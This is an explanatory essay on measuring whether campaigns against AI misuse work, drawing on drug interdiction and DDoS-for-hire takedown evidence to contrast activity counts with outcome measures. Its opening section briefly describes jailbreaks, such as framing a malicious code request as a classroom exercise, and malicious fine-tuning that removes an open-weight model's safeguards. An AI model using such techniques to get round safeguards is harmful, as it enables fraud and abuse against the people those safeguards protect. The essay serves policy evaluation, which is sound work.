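# How to measure whether campaigns against AI misuse work

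## What a campaign against AI misuse can count

Campaigns against AI misuse are sustained efforts by governments, AI developers and online platforms to stop people from using AI for fraud, hacking, sexual abuse, weapons development and similar ends. Campaigners ban user accounts, take down harmful models and websites, hold back their strongest systems and seize smuggled computer chips. They often publish activity metrics, which count what they did, such as how many accounts they banned in a quarter or how many models they removed. Finding out whether misuse became harder or rarer requires outcome metrics, which measure changes in access (the price of a working tool, the time it takes to get one, how often it fails) or in harm (the number of victims, the money lost).

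The gap between these two kinds of number depends a good deal on the technology, because campaigners have much more power over some AI systems than over others.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and their safeguards

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text, code or images. The developer of a hosted model keeps the parameters on servers it controls. Users send requests over the internet and get back only the answers. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request, close an account, quickly change the model or withdraw it.

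An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People who run their own copies need no account, and the developer cannot see what they do with them. A website can make a harmful model harder to find by deleting its listing, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved, which keep working. Developers can cut off access to a hosted model by banning accounts, but bans do not stop people from using an open-weight model they have downloaded.

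Safeguards are measures a developer uses to try to keep a model from helping with harm. Some are built into the model by training it to decline certain requests. Others operate outside the model, including filters that screen requests and answers, identity checks for sensitive uses, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked, such as a request for malicious code presented as a classroom exercise. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's parameters, and a developer who notices one in a hosted model can try to fix the weakness for every user at once.

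Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which shifts its parameters toward a particular task. Businesses use it for ordinary purposes such as sorting invoices. Malicious fine-tuning uses the same technique to remove a model's safeguards or add a harmful capability. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power can do this in private, with no outer filters or investigators unless that person adds them. Some developers therefore work on tamper resistance, which is the effort needed to undo an open-weight model's safeguards or restore a capability the developer left out.

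A hosted model's capabilities can also spread through unauthorised distillation, in which a rival sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers, against the provider's terms. Or the dangerous capability may appear later in a model that anyone can download. A developer that withholds a strong model therefore often hopes to gain time. The time bought is the delay between a capability's first appearance and its availability to the people the restriction targets. If a hacking capability appears in a restricted model in January and criminals can download a model with an equal capability in October, the time bought is nine months.

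### From a ban to a victim

Several steps lie between a campaigner's action and a fall in the number of victims, and the effect can shrink or disappear at any of them. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts, each belonging to a different fraudster who uses the model to write scam messages. Within a week, 600 of these people have opened new accounts and 250 have moved to another company's model. Only the other 150 have less access, and of these, 100 go back to writing messages by hand, which takes them an extra hour a day, and 50 give up. The developer can truthfully report 1,000 bans, but the number of victims may drop only a little, or not at all if other fraudsters target the same people.

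The table sets out the chain with a typical metric at each link.

| Link | Typical metric | Why the next link may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign action | Accounts banned, models removed, chips seized | Users return, or find another supplier |
| Access | Price of a working account or model, time to obtain one | Those who lost access had no serious plans |
| Attempted misuse | Share of attempts that fail | Persistent users try again until one attempt works |
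| Capability gained | Uplift over other available tools | Some other part of the crime was the bottleneck |
| Harm | Victims, money lost | |

The top row holds activity metrics and some interdiction metrics. Interdiction metrics are based on what campaigners intercepted on its way to users, such as the number of chips seized or the share of all smuggled chips that were seized. The share is much more informative, but calculating it requires an estimate of the total number smuggled, because smugglers don't report it.

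Uplift is what an AI system adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what other available tools give. Researchers can measure it by setting two groups the same task, one with the model and one with only a search engine and textbooks. A model may do very well on a test of dangerous skills and still give little uplift. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) made this argument about phishing (fraud by deceptive message) in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, but so can people, and writing the email is a small part of an operation that also needs infrastructure and expertise. They noted that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. They acknowledged that criminals might just be slow to adopt the tools, and their figures predate much stronger models,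 so the example cannot settle what AI adds to phishing now. But if writing was never what limited fraudsters, a campaign that denies them a writing tool will not reduce fraud much, even if it succeeds completely at the earlier links.

Researchers have so far put more effort into measuring AI models than into measuring what happens to people. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 academic articles and sorted them by the part of the system they assess. They found that 57.3 per cent assess the model, 42.6 per cent its output and 25.4 per cent the interaction between users and outputs (a measure can fall under several headings). They concluded that many of the measures have little connection to where people experience harm. The measures cover fairness, transparency, privacy and the like, and hardly any concern criminal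 misuse, so the finding is only indirect evidence about misuse campaigns.

### Outputs and outcomes

Public administrators have established terms for measuring what a program does and what it achieves. In the United States, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 first required most federal agencies to set goals and measure performance, and a January 2011 law substantially modified it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* (2012). The revised text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Government and agency performance plans* (2011), defines an output measure as "the tabulation, calculation, or recording of activity or effort" and an outcome measure as "an assessment of the results of a program activity compared to its intended purpose".

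The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses slightly finer categories. Its *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (2011) separates process (the type or level of activity), outputs (the products and services a programme directly delivers) and outcomes (the results of those products and services). For a ban campaign, the hours investigators spend reviewing accounts would be process, the bans would be outputs, and a fall in fraud would be an outcome. Hours and bans are both activity metrics.

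The statute binds federal agencies, not AI companies, but two of its requirements would also work well for companies. Each agency must use a balanced set of indicators, including outputs and outcomes as appropriate, and must state the limitations of its data and how it will compensate for them. An AI developer that followed the same standard would publish an estimate of how much misuse it had missed alongside the number of accounts it had banned.

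Outputs are easier to report than outcomes. A developer knows its ban total the same day, is clearly responsible for it, and can assign more staff if it looks low. A fall in fraud appears much later in bank and police statistics, after a new payment rule, a recession and other companies' efforts have also affected the figure. Similarly, *key terms*, a performance measurement glossary from King County's government, notes that many factors and jurisdictions influence broad indicators such as property crime rates, which take longer to change and over which an organisation has less control. Evaluation suffers as a result. GAO remarked in 2011 that most federal agencies used performance measures to track their progress, but few seemed to regularly study in depth whether their programmes had an effect.

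The King County glossary uses "initial outcomes" for results that a programme can achieve fairly soon and that link logically to later ones. An access metric, such as the black-market price of a working account, could be one. A developer could check the price every week. A lasting rise would suggest that supply had tightened, but the developer would still need evidence that higher prices led to fewer victims.

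### What a count leaves out

Even a good outcome metric has to be compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the campaign. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021) defines an impact evaluation as a study that estimates this counterfactual. For example, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks attacks, saw phishing rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. If an AI developer had begun banning phishing accounts that same month, anyone comparing phishing levels before and after the bans would have credited the bans with the whole drop.

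Displacement occurs when banned users or suppliers move to another service, model, place or method. For example, a fraudster who loses an account with one developer may switch to a competitor's model or run an open-weight model on a home computer. The ban looks successful in the first developer's records because the account is inactive, and the move can be detected only with data from elsewhere.

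Replacement is the return of a removed account, site or model, or the arrival of a new one in its place. It can raise the number of removals when a campaign is failing, because it creates more to remove. For example, a hosting platform deletes a model that makes abusive images, and the next day another user uploads a copy under a new name. When the platform deletes the copy too, its total rises to two, but the public can obtain as many such models as after the first deletion.

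The detection rate is the share of all misuse that the campaigners find, and they usually do not know it. Its importance follows from simple arithmetic:

accounts banned = detection rate × accounts engaged in misuse

The number of accounts a developer bans does not by itself show whether misuse rose or fell. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts in spring and 2,000 in summer. If it found 10 per cent of abusive accounts both times, misuse doubled from 10,000 accounts to 20,000. If better tools raised its detection rate from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, misuse halved from 10,000 accounts to 5,000. Drug seizure totals are ambiguous for the same reason. Measuring the change in misuse requires an estimate of the detection rate from a source other than the bans.

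### When the count becomes a target

The count is already incomplete, and it gets worse once people's pay, budgets or reputations depend on it. In the 1970s, two social scientists described how this happens.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in full in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In the classic example, a police department's standing depends on the share of crimes it solves, and officers can raise that share by not recording a complaint until they have solved it.

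Charles Goodhart, a British economist, had a similar idea while studying central banking. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his original paper, Goodhart (1984) examined the troubled results of a new approach to monetary management that the British authorities had adopted in 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia first published the paper in a volume from a 1975 conference in Sydney, and identifies it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The catchier version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by Marilyn Strathern in 1997 (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*).

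*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding ring sales, which may well predict births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales would no longer predict births.

Both Goodhart's law and Campbell's law would apply to a ban quota. Suppose a developer's investigators ban about 2,000 accounts a month, and that figure has so far risen and fallen with the amount of serious misuse. Management now demands 5,000. The investigators can reach that number without banning any capable criminals if they sweep up dormant accounts and crude spammers, count one person's ten accounts as ten bans, or lower the threshold until it catches legitimate security researchers. The total then no longer tracks misuse, as Goodhart's law predicts. Meanwhile, the investigators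 neglect slow cases against careful operators, because a month's work on one yields a single ban. This is the corruption of the process that Campbell's law describes.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate the mechanisms behind such failures, and several apply here. In the cobra effect, an incentive leads someone to raise the metric in a way its designer had not considered. The name comes from a perhaps legendary bounty on dead snakes in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The equivalent under a ban quota would be to leave sign-up checks weak, since every offender who comes back supplies another ban. Adversaries can also exploit a metric they know about. A fraud ring that expects investigators to chase volume could run hundreds of cheap decoy accounts and keep its few valuable ones quiet. Even when everyone acts in good faith, choosing the top scorer on an imperfect measure also selects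 for noise. A detection method that a developer adopts because it produced the most bans in a trial will therefore tend to do worse afterwards than it did in the trial.

Outcome metrics can also be manipulated. A platform that promised to halve victim reports could do so by hiding the reporting form. But campaigners have less control over prices on a criminal market, or losses that a bank records, than over numbers they generate themselves.

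Activity is still worth counting. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) starts from the premise that metrics are useful for measuring systems and motivating people, and attributes their flaws to naive application. GAO says continuous performance measurement can warn managers early and provide accountability to the public, and activity counts can serve both purposes. Outcome data arrive late, but if a developer's bans fall by half in a week, something has broken or the offenders have changed their methods, and staff can investigate long before any crime statistic changes.

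Activity counts also help explain why a campaign failed. Suppose fraud losses stay level for a year after a campaign begins. If the developer closed only a few dozen accounts in that time, the campaign was too small to test its theory. If it closed 50,000 and the price of a working account did not change, the likely explanation is replacement or displacement, and more bans of the same kind would do little good. An evaluator with only the loss figures could not tell these cases apart. Activity counts are also needed because bans sometimes fall on innocent people, and outsiders can judge how often only if the developer publishes how many accounts it closed and how many it restored on appeal.

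## Drug interdiction: seizures, prices and purity

Interdiction metrics are most familiar from the drug trade, where navies, coast guards and customs services intercept cocaine and other drugs on their way from producing to consuming countries and publish the total weight seized. American auditors have long doubted what these totals prove. GAO's 1990 review of programmes at the Customs Service, the Coast Guard and the Border Patrol was titled *Drug Interdiction: Funding Continues to Increase but Program Effectiveness Is Unknown*.

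The doubt comes from a simple equation, which has the same form as the one for account bans:

S = r × F

Here S is the quantity seized, F is the total flow smugglers send, and r is the share of the flow that agencies intercept. Suppose smugglers send 500 tons of cocaine towards a country in one year and agencies seize 100 tons. The next year the agencies seize 200 tons. There are at least three possible explanations for the doubling.

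| | Share seized (r) | Flow (F), tons | Seized (S), tons | Reaches users, tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Enforcement improves, flow stays the same | 40% | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Trafficking doubles, enforcement stays the same | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Enforcement improves, smugglers replace what they lose | 33% | 600 | 200 | 400 |

In the last row, enforcement did improve, but users still received 400 tons because smugglers shipped another 100 tons to cover their extra losses. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) describe this response in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*. If police seize a third of all drugs every year, suppliers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram users consume.

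Telling these histories apart requires an estimate of F. The White House drug policy office estimated that between 325 and 675 metric tons of cocaine may have been moving towards the United States in 2004. If agencies had seized 130 tons that year, they would have stopped 40 per cent of the flow on the low estimate and 19 per cent on the high one. GAO's *Drug Control* (2005) concluded that the range was too wide to be useful for assessing interdiction at sea.

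### Enforcement as a tax

Economists got around the problem by looking at price, which buyers and undercover police can observe without knowing the flow. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the reasoning in a 1986 essay, "Risks and Prices". Drug dealers want to make money, so when enforcement raises their costs, they charge users more. Those costs include seized drugs and cash, and the extra pay that people demand for risking prison or violence. Enforcement therefore acts almost like a tax on suppliers. If it works, the price goes up and people buy less.

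Caulkins and Reuter attributed 33 per cent of the retail price of cocaine in 1990 to compensation for physical risk and 24 per cent to compensation for the risk of prison. Retail labour accounted for 13 per cent, importing for 12 per cent, the seizure of drugs and assets for 8 to 11 per cent, and the wholesale price in Colombia for 1 per cent. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, whereas the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same trip.

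The price has to be adjusted for purity, since dealers often respond to a shortage by diluting the drug and charging the same for a bag. The purity-adjusted price is the price per gram of the pure drug:

purity-adjusted price = price per gram ÷ purity

A gram of powder that costs $100 and is 50 per cent cocaine has a purity-adjusted price of $200. If dealers cut the purity to 25 per cent and still charge $100, the adjusted price doubles to $400.

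How much a higher price reduces harm depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in consumption for each 1 per cent change in price. If the elasticity is −0.5 and the price rises by 20 per cent, consumption falls by 10 per cent and users spend 8 per cent more in total (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Overdoses and dependence should fall, because they are mostly a result of consumption. But thefts by users who need money and violence between dealers depend more on spending, so they may increase.

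The American record fits the model badly. Caulkins and Reuter thought a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was plausibly more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the purity-adjusted price fell by three quarters over that period. They suggest that the industry's growth may have lowered wholesale and retail costs enough to outweigh the added risk. Prices might also have fallen further with less enforcement, which a price series alone cannot rule out.

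Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, report that prohibition keeps drug prices far above legal-market levels. They found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, imprisonment or seizure pushes prices up further, although the studies were few and had serious problems. *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*, which compares markups on cocaine with those on legal goods, also finds that prohibition raises prices, but by less than earlier research had suggested. A high price therefore supports the claim that prohibition restricts supply, but it is poor evidence that last year's additional patrols had any effect.

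Price also doesn't track consumption closely over long periods. The estimated number of chronic cocaine users in the United States fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, even though the drug had become much cheaper since the early 1980s. An evaluator who inferred use from price alone would have wrongly concluded that it had risen. Caulkins and Reuter attribute the slow decline in demand since the early 1990s to heavy users ageing, dying or quitting.

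### Why seizures early in the supply chain move the retail price little

A drug is cheapest to replace near its source. A gram of cocaine that cost barely $1 when it left Colombia sold for more than $100 on the street in Chicago. If enforcement in Colombia raised that cost to about $5 and dealers passed on only the extra $4, the Chicago price would rise by about 4 per cent.

Caulkins and Reuter work through a similar case at the American border. Heroin sells for $50,000 a kilogram at import in El Paso and for the equivalent of $500,000 a kilogram in small bags in Chicago. Better interdiction raises the import price by half, to $75,000. In the "additive" model, each dealer along the chain passes on the extra $25,000, plus a little for losses, so the retail price rises by only about 5 per cent. In the "multiplicative" model, many of a dealer's costs grow with the value of the stock, because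 valuable stock is more tempting to thieves and dishonest employees, so the retail price also rises by half, to $750,000.

Most analyses of interdiction have assumed the additive model and concluded that seizures at the border do little to reduce drug use. Price data from the 1980s and early 1990s seemed to fit the multiplicative model better, but prices at every level were falling in those years, and a common cause could have pushed them all down. Caulkins and Reuter call the question open and suspect that the answer lies between the two models.

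Later figures from Colombia point the same way. In an article for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the economists Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo reported that the supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 to 200 metric tons as interdiction intensified. Between 2006 and 2009 the American price per pure gram rose from $40 to $68 wholesale and from about $135 to about $185 for purchases of two grams or less. A purely additive chain would have raised the retail price by the same $28 as the wholesale price, to about $163, while a purely multiplicative one would have raised it to about $230. The actual price was between them, somewhat closer to the additive figure. Other influences on price may have changed over those three years, but the episode is evidence that interdiction in a source country can affect street prices. The retail price rose by only 37 per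 cent, however, for a fall of about 60 per cent in Colombian supply.

### The methamphetamine shutdown of 1995

Long-run trends reflect enforcement along with everything else that changes in a drug market. A sudden shock, such as the one in the United States in 1995, is easier to interpret. Methamphetamine producers depended on precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, especially ephedrine, which companies sold legally in medicines. A new law tightened record-keeping for ephedrine products and let the Drug Enforcement Administration revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors.

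In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one condition abruptly enough to reveal its effects. They compared the market and its users before and after the shutdown, and followed both until supply recovered. The New Republic, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, noted that the data came from California and welcomed the study as an addition to a "generally data-free debate".

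The price of methamphetamine tripled, and purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50 per cent and admissions for treatment by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. Use had been rising before the shutdown, so the earlier trend would not explain the drop. The agreement between prices and hospital admissions is also persuasive, because they come from separate records and an error in one would be unlikely to appear in the other.

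Supply recovered quickly. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests came close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. An evaluator who tracked only the price would have concluded more than a year too early that the effect had ended, and one who checked only after two years might have missed it entirely.

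Felony arrests for methamphetamine fell by 50 per cent during the shortage. If police had measured success by arrests, the campaign would have seemed to be failing when it was most effective. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of substantial reductions in property or violent crime, so the health gains did not extend to every harm that people blame on the drug.

One shutdown in a market with two dominant suppliers cannot show what enforcement achieves where hundreds of small suppliers compete. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, studied a more dispersed source of precursors, over-the-counter medicines. American states restricted sales at different times, so the economists could compare states that had acted with states that had not yet. They estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by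 36 per cent. Local production fell, but users could still buy methamphetamine made elsewhere, so price and purity are better guides to access than the number of laboratories.

### Violence as a side effect

An intervention that makes a drug scarce can also cause harm elsewhere. In *Scarcity without Leviathan*, Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) used month-to-month variation in Colombian cocaine seizures to examine whether seizures increased violence in Mexico, whose traffickers buy most of their cocaine from Colombia. A local feud in Mexico is unlikely to affect whether an operation in Colombia succeeds in a given month, so if violence in Mexico rises after large seizures, scarcity is a plausible cause.

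*Scarcity without Leviathan* found that violence in Mexico rose when Colombian supply fell, and that it rose more in municipalities near the United States and in those with several cartels. According to the paper, the decline in supply between 2006 and 2009 could account for 10 to 14 per cent of the increase in violence, so most of the increase had other causes.

The proposed mechanism depends on inelastic demand. A shortage then raises the price by proportionately more than it reduces sales, so the trade as a whole earns more. Castillo, Mejia and Restrepo (2014) argued in the working-paper version that this gives traffickers more to fight over, with no courts to settle ownership. Castillo and Kronick (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War*, using a theoretical model in which seizures can increase traffickers' profits and higher profits fuel violence. In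 their model, the state can reduce violence without increasing supply only by targeting the most violent traffickers.

The Mexican case shows how much an evaluation's result depends on which places and outcomes it covers. A study that measured only American street prices would count the Colombian seizures as a success and leave out the deaths in Mexico.

### How American agencies set and report their targets

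The agencies that patrol the sea routes to the United States have mostly reported quantities and shares of drugs, and seldom prices. In 2005 they did not agree on what to count. According to GAO, the Coast Guard's measures concerned the flow of cocaine through the transit zone, the sea between South America and the United States. The Defense Department planned to count disrupted shipments, and the customs agency planned measures that were not specific to the zone.

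The Coast Guard's main measure has been its removal rate, which is the amount of cocaine it removes from noncommercial vessels divided by the known flow of cocaine on such vessels. The amount removed includes what the Coast Guard seizes and what it sees smugglers throw overboard, sink or destroy because of its actions. Federal agencies compile the known flow in a shared database and reconcile it at quarterly meetings. The rate is an attempt to report r instead of S.

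The weakness of the removal rate is its denominator, the estimated flow of drugs. The Homeland Security inspector general (DHS OIG, 2012) compared the database with an older interagency estimate of the flow. The database gave higher totals, and so a lower removal rate, because it included low-confidence reports of shipments that the older estimate left out. A change of database could therefore make the Coast Guard look less effective even if smuggling stayed the same. Better intelligence could also lower the rate, by adding shipments to the known flow faster than ships can intercept them. The task force that monitors the zone made visual contact with less than a third of the drug movements it knew about, according to a passage from GAO's 2005 report reproduced in Drug War Facts' *Ship Days and Flight Hours Spent by US Military on Drug Interdiction*.

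According to the database, the removal rate fell from 16.6 per cent in fiscal year 2007 to 11.6 per cent in 2011. The targets were 15.5 per cent for 2011 and 16.5 per cent for 2012. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) found that the service missed its removal-rate target every year from 2015 to 2024, although it lowered the target three times to make it more attainable. Officials told GAO that they base targets on factors including past performance, the ships and aircraft they expect to have, and the estimated flow. Such a target is a reasonable test of whether the fleet did as well as planners expected, but it has no direct connection to whether cocaine became scarcer in American cities.

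GAO's figures also show that seizures depend on effort. After migration by sea surged, the Coast Guard moved ships and aircraft to respond to it and cut its hours on drug interdiction by 62 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Its drug seizures fell from 218 to 112, and the weight it seized fell from 143 to 110 metric tons. These declines reflect the cut in hours, so they are not evidence that trafficking fell.

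Coast Guard officials say that neither the removal rate nor the tonnage removed captures their efforts well. In 2021 and 2022 they introduced four additional measures, which cover the quality of the targeting information that crews receive, the time a ship or aircraft spends in position to intercept smugglers, and the number of interdictions it makes in a given period. These are fairer to crews, who do not control how many ships the service can send. But they measure how well the service uses its fleet, so they are less direct measures of drug access and harm than the removal rate is. In 2005 GAO asked for better measures of transit-zone operations, and in September 2024 it reported that agencies in the maritime task forces still had not consistently assessed their efforts.

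In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific, that it said were carrying drugs. President Trump claimed that each destroyed boat saved 25,000 American lives. His claim converts an activity count into a harm estimate by assuming that traffickers do not replace the cargo and that its would-be users do not buy from someone else. The last row of the table above shows how the benefit changes if traffickers do replace the cargo. GAO's interdiction figures stop in September 2024, so they provide a baseline for the campaign but no measure of its effect. A credible test would check whether the purity-adjusted price of cocaine rose after the strikes began and whether shipments moved to other routes.

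### What seizure data are good for

Seizure records still have advantages. Officers can weigh a cargo the same day, and the result does not depend on surveys of people who have reasons to lie. Seizures also cost traffickers money, accounting for 8 to 11 per cent of the price of cocaine in 1990, so a campaign that neither seized drugs nor deterred anyone would have no obvious way to raise prices.

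Seizure counts are most useful in combination with other data. Castillo and his colleagues needed month-by-month records of Colombian seizures to estimate the effect of scarcity on Mexican violence. Combined with patrol hours, seizure counts can help managers decide where to send ships. Between 2021 and 2023, the Coast Guard's seizures per hour of drug patrol rose by about a third. This could mean that it kept its best-placed patrols or that more smugglers were at sea, and either possibility would be worth investigating.

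Seizure totals are a poor measure of deterrence, because if patrols deterred every smuggler, the total would be zero. To account for this, an older Coast Guard instruction paired the seizure rate with a "smuggler success rate", which divided the cocaine that got through by an estimate of what smugglers would otherwise have sent. This is the right comparison, but what smugglers would have sent is even harder to estimate than the actual flow.

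The most informative measures in the drug cases were purity-adjusted price and hospital admissions, especially when researchers could track them through a sudden change in supply and for long enough afterwards to see supply recover. The share of the flow seized was only as useful as the estimate of the total flow. Researchers could not tell from the seizure total alone whether enforcement had improved or the trade had grown. Counts of confiscated AI chips or closed websites have the same limitation.

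## Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire websites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that ordinary users cannot get through. People who lack the skill to launch one can buy it from a "booter" or "stresser", a website that attacks the address a subscriber enters. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and about $20 buys unlimited use. The attacks typically last five to ten minutes. Most are too weak to shut down a major site, but they can disconnect a rival from an online game, and teenagers have used them to disrupt online school exams.

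Police have seized DDoS-for-hire websites, or booters, in waves since 2018, and they usually announce how many sites they seized each time. Researchers have good evidence of what happened to victims afterward because they can count the attacks directly, whereas drug researchers had to infer scarcity from price.

### Counting the attacks

Many booters rely on reflection. The booter sends small requests to badly configured servers, called reflectors, and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. These requests use UDP, an internet protocol that lets a server reply without first confirming the sender's address.

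Researchers take advantage of this by running honeypots, decoy servers that look like usable reflectors. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the decoy logs the time and the victim's address but doesn't pass on the flood. Decoys miss some attacks, but researchers can estimate roughly how many from the leaked logs of several booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared one decoy network's records with the log of a large booter called Webstresser. The decoys recorded 97 per cent of the attacks that used one of three common protocols, but only 33 per cent of all the attacks that probably relied on reflection. Drug agencies have no comparable estimate of their detection rate.

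Booters also publish running totals of their attacks to attract customers. They could inflate these totals, and Collier and colleagues excluded one booter whose totals were regularly multiples of 1,000. Statistical tests on the ten most active booters found no sign of invented numbers, and the totals dropped at the same times as the decoy records. Internet companies' own traffic records are a third source. After a seizure, police can also redirect a booter's address to a warning page that logs everyone who tries to visit.

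### The waves of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI began seizing the domains (web addresses) of the largest booters. The US Department of Justice's *Federal Prosecutors in Los Angeles and Alaska Charge 6 Defendants* put the total at 48. A second wave followed on 5 May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) evaluated both waves. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, and the team had visited 207 booters every Monday to record their published totals, so they had good data from before the seizures.

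By the researchers' count, the first wave took down 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of the booters operating at the time. Twenty-five of the 48 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. The second wave took down 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first wave. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

To estimate the effect on attacks, Vu and colleagues used an interrupted time series. This method uses the trend and seasonal pattern in the data to predict what would have happened without an intervention, then compares the prediction with the actual count. In simplified form, their model was:

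log(expected weekly attacks) = trend + time of year + b × takedown

"Takedown" equals 1 in the weeks when the seizures might have had an effect and 0 otherwise, so b measures how far attacks in those weeks departed from the prediction. For one decoy network, b was −0.499. Since e^−0.499 is about 0.61, attacks were about 39 per cent lower than expected. The table gives the results for the first wave, with the study's coefficients converted into percentages in the same way.

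| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Estimated fall due to the first wave (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys, UDP | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% (3% to 62%) |
| AmpPot decoys, UDP | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% (13% to 63%) |
| Netscout, a network security company, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% (4% to 26%) |
| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | 1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals, all types | 55 million to 45 million | 13% (5% to 20%) |

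The booters' totals are roughly 700 to 1,200 times the decoy counts, so they are useful only for changes over time. The Netscout figures for TCP, a protocol that booters use less for reflection, show why the model matters. The raw count fell by a fifth, but the estimated effect of the 2022 seizures was close to zero. TCP attacks had also fallen significantly around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. With a simple comparison, the whole drop would have been attributed to the police.

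All four sources of attack data showed a significant fall in UDP attacks or in total attacks, which is much stronger evidence than any one source alone. The size of the fall is less certain because the data cover only two winters, so the model cannot cleanly separate the effect of the takedown from that of Christmas. The researchers also chose the length of the effect partly by looking at the data, which makes an effect easier to find. They describe the measured fall as an upper bound that may include the effects of other events.

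The fall in attacks lasted about six weeks at most. In the Hopscotch data, attacks then rose above their earlier level. The second wave of takedowns had no significant effect in any dataset. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, leaving those ready to rebuild. But the second wave was also much smaller than the first, so a larger one might have had an effect.

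The takedowns look more effective when measured by website visits, because the reopened sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than the originals had. If the police had monitored only the seized booters and their replacements, they could have reported a lasting success even though attacks recovered. The published totals suggest that new, smaller booters made up the difference. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves.

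Some customers did not notice that their booter had been taken down. Months after the first wave of takedowns, software using one customer's access key was still sending a seized domain hundreds of requests a day for three-hour attacks on the same few victims. These requests failed, but the new booters were already serving other customers.

### What "60 sites seized" includes

The police seized 62 domains across the two waves, so their claim of more than 60 sites was accurate. That count measures the scale of the operation, which was about four times that of a 2018 takedown of 15 domains. It also shows that investigators could gather enough evidence for dozens of court orders and that domain companies would carry them out.

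The number of seized domains is a much less useful measure of supply. The 62 domains belonged to only 50 booters, because some booters had more than one domain and police seized nine booters twice. Of the 50, 27 came back. The nine that police seized again added to the total twice, as returning users do in a count of account bans.

The total also counts every site equally, although the five most popular seized domains received 41 per cent of the visits to the police's warning pages. It leaves out booters that opened after the seizures. Announcing that 23 of 50 booters closed for good and that attacks fell for about six weeks would have been more informative.

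### Arrests, sentences, takedowns and adverts

Collier and colleagues compared several other ways police can act against booters, using weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019. They found five significant falls in attacks and matched each to an event.

| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
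| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of Mirai, software that hijacked devices for attacks (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three people (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The forum closure had the longest effect. A phone call between an FBI agent and the forum's owner prompted it, so it would not have appeared in a count of domains or arrests. The call came weeks after the arrest of vDOS's alleged operators and the release of Mirai's source code, and these events may also have contributed to the closure.

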